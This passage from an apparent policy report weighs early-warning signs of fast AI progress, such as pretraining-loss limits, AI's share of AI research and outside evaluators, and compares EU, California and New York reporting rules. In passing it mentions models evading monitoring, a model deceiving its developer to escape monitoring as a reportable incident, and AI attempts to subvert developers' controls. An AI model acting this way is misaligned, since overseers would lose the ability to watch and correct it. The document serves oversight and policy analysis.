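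Comparing loss across companies is difficult but probably possible. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 180. One company divides the passage into 200 tokens, for a loss of 0.90 per token, and the other into 250, for a loss of 0.72. Only the second falls below a limit of 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was easy. Mowshowitz thinks how loss changes within a family of models matters most for spotting a jump at one company, so making loss comparable across companies is less urgent.

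**Anthropic's reply.** Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技 reports three objections:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.
- **Companies can game it.** Changes to training can make the loss look worse at almost no cost to the model's real abilities.
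- **It could move effort into reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this would bring more risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z would give it a probability of zero, so one Z in the test would make the loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick easily, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual tokenizer or training objective was cheating. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game.

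Larsen and colleagues still support the limits, because an imperfect agreement could improve over time. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit kept those methods out of large training runs. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, capability could rise very quickly. At 14 points a year, a limit that held back all progress for six months could lead to a catch-up of up to seven points. A forecaster would have to recognise this jump as delayed progress rather than a faster rate of progress.

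Other proposals would distort the record in different ways. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on computing power, followed by mandatory delays before companies deploy a model. Such delays would lengthen release lags, making public scores a worse guide to what companies already have. According to 凤凰网科技, Amodei proposes that companies wait a while after training a new model before using it to develop stronger ones. That would target AI's contribution to research more directly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether companies were complying.

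**AI's share of AI research.** Kaplan also wants companies to track capability after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic had already proposed some measures in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

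These measures could rise before the next model appears, so they could be early signs of a change in the rate of progress. But AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by much. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. If he is right, the eightfold increase in code would be a misleading estimate of how much faster research is going.

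*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several measures because none captures automation perfectly. If AI made more high-stakes decisions while people found more faults in its work, the two trends together would be more worrying than either alone. The paper describes headcount, computing power and the share of spending that goes to capital instead of staff as relatively easy to track.

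Staff surveys are also cheap, but they make poor warning signs. In May METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought the report overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A warning sign triggered only by full automation could therefore come too late.

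Outside evaluators with internal access can examine unreleased models and check a company's own figures. Anthropic plans to host several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These organisations would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the new measures.

Anthropic removed some evidence from what METR published about its work there, but the terms of publication still let METR state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. For a warning sign, a company and its evaluator could agree on a threshold beforehand and let the evaluator announce whether the company had crossed it, even if the evidence stayed secret.

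| Sign | What it could catch early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | A stronger base model before later training | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability after all training | A jump from either stage | Hard tests are running out |
| AI's share of research | A coming rise in the rate of progress | Output can grow much more than progress |
| Outside evaluators | A hidden jump at one company | Depends on access and permission to publish |

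A forecaster who could have only one of these four should probably choose evaluators, because they can examine the other three. But evaluators visit only a few companies from time to time, while a forecaster can compare published loss and test scores after every new model.

### What companies must report about internal models

Laws can make some of this reporting compulsory. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report before it puts one of the most capable models on the EU market. The report describes how people have used the model so far, including to develop other models. It can therefore reveal internal use, but it may arrive months after that use began.

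The AI Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. This notice can come before release, but it gives the amount of computing power, not a capability score. The rules are harder to apply to a model that a company never intends to put on the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

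California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report incidents whether or not they have released the model. New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

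None of these rules requires a company to publish test scores for a model it keeps to itself. A forecaster may learn that an incident occurred, but will not get a new data point for the capability series. The summaries of internal risk under California's rule also go to a state office, not to the public.

The California and New York laws may also miss important models, because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 凤凰网科技 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. If the laws count operations as Anthropic does, their duties on internal use would not cover those models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should catch more of them.

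Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect figures confidentially and combine them across the industry. The figures they suggest include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert its developers' controls, and how computing power is divided. A government could publish such totals without revealing any one company's secrets. But an industry total can hide a jump at a single company, as the ECI frontier can, so officials would need to check each company's figures for jumps before adding them up.
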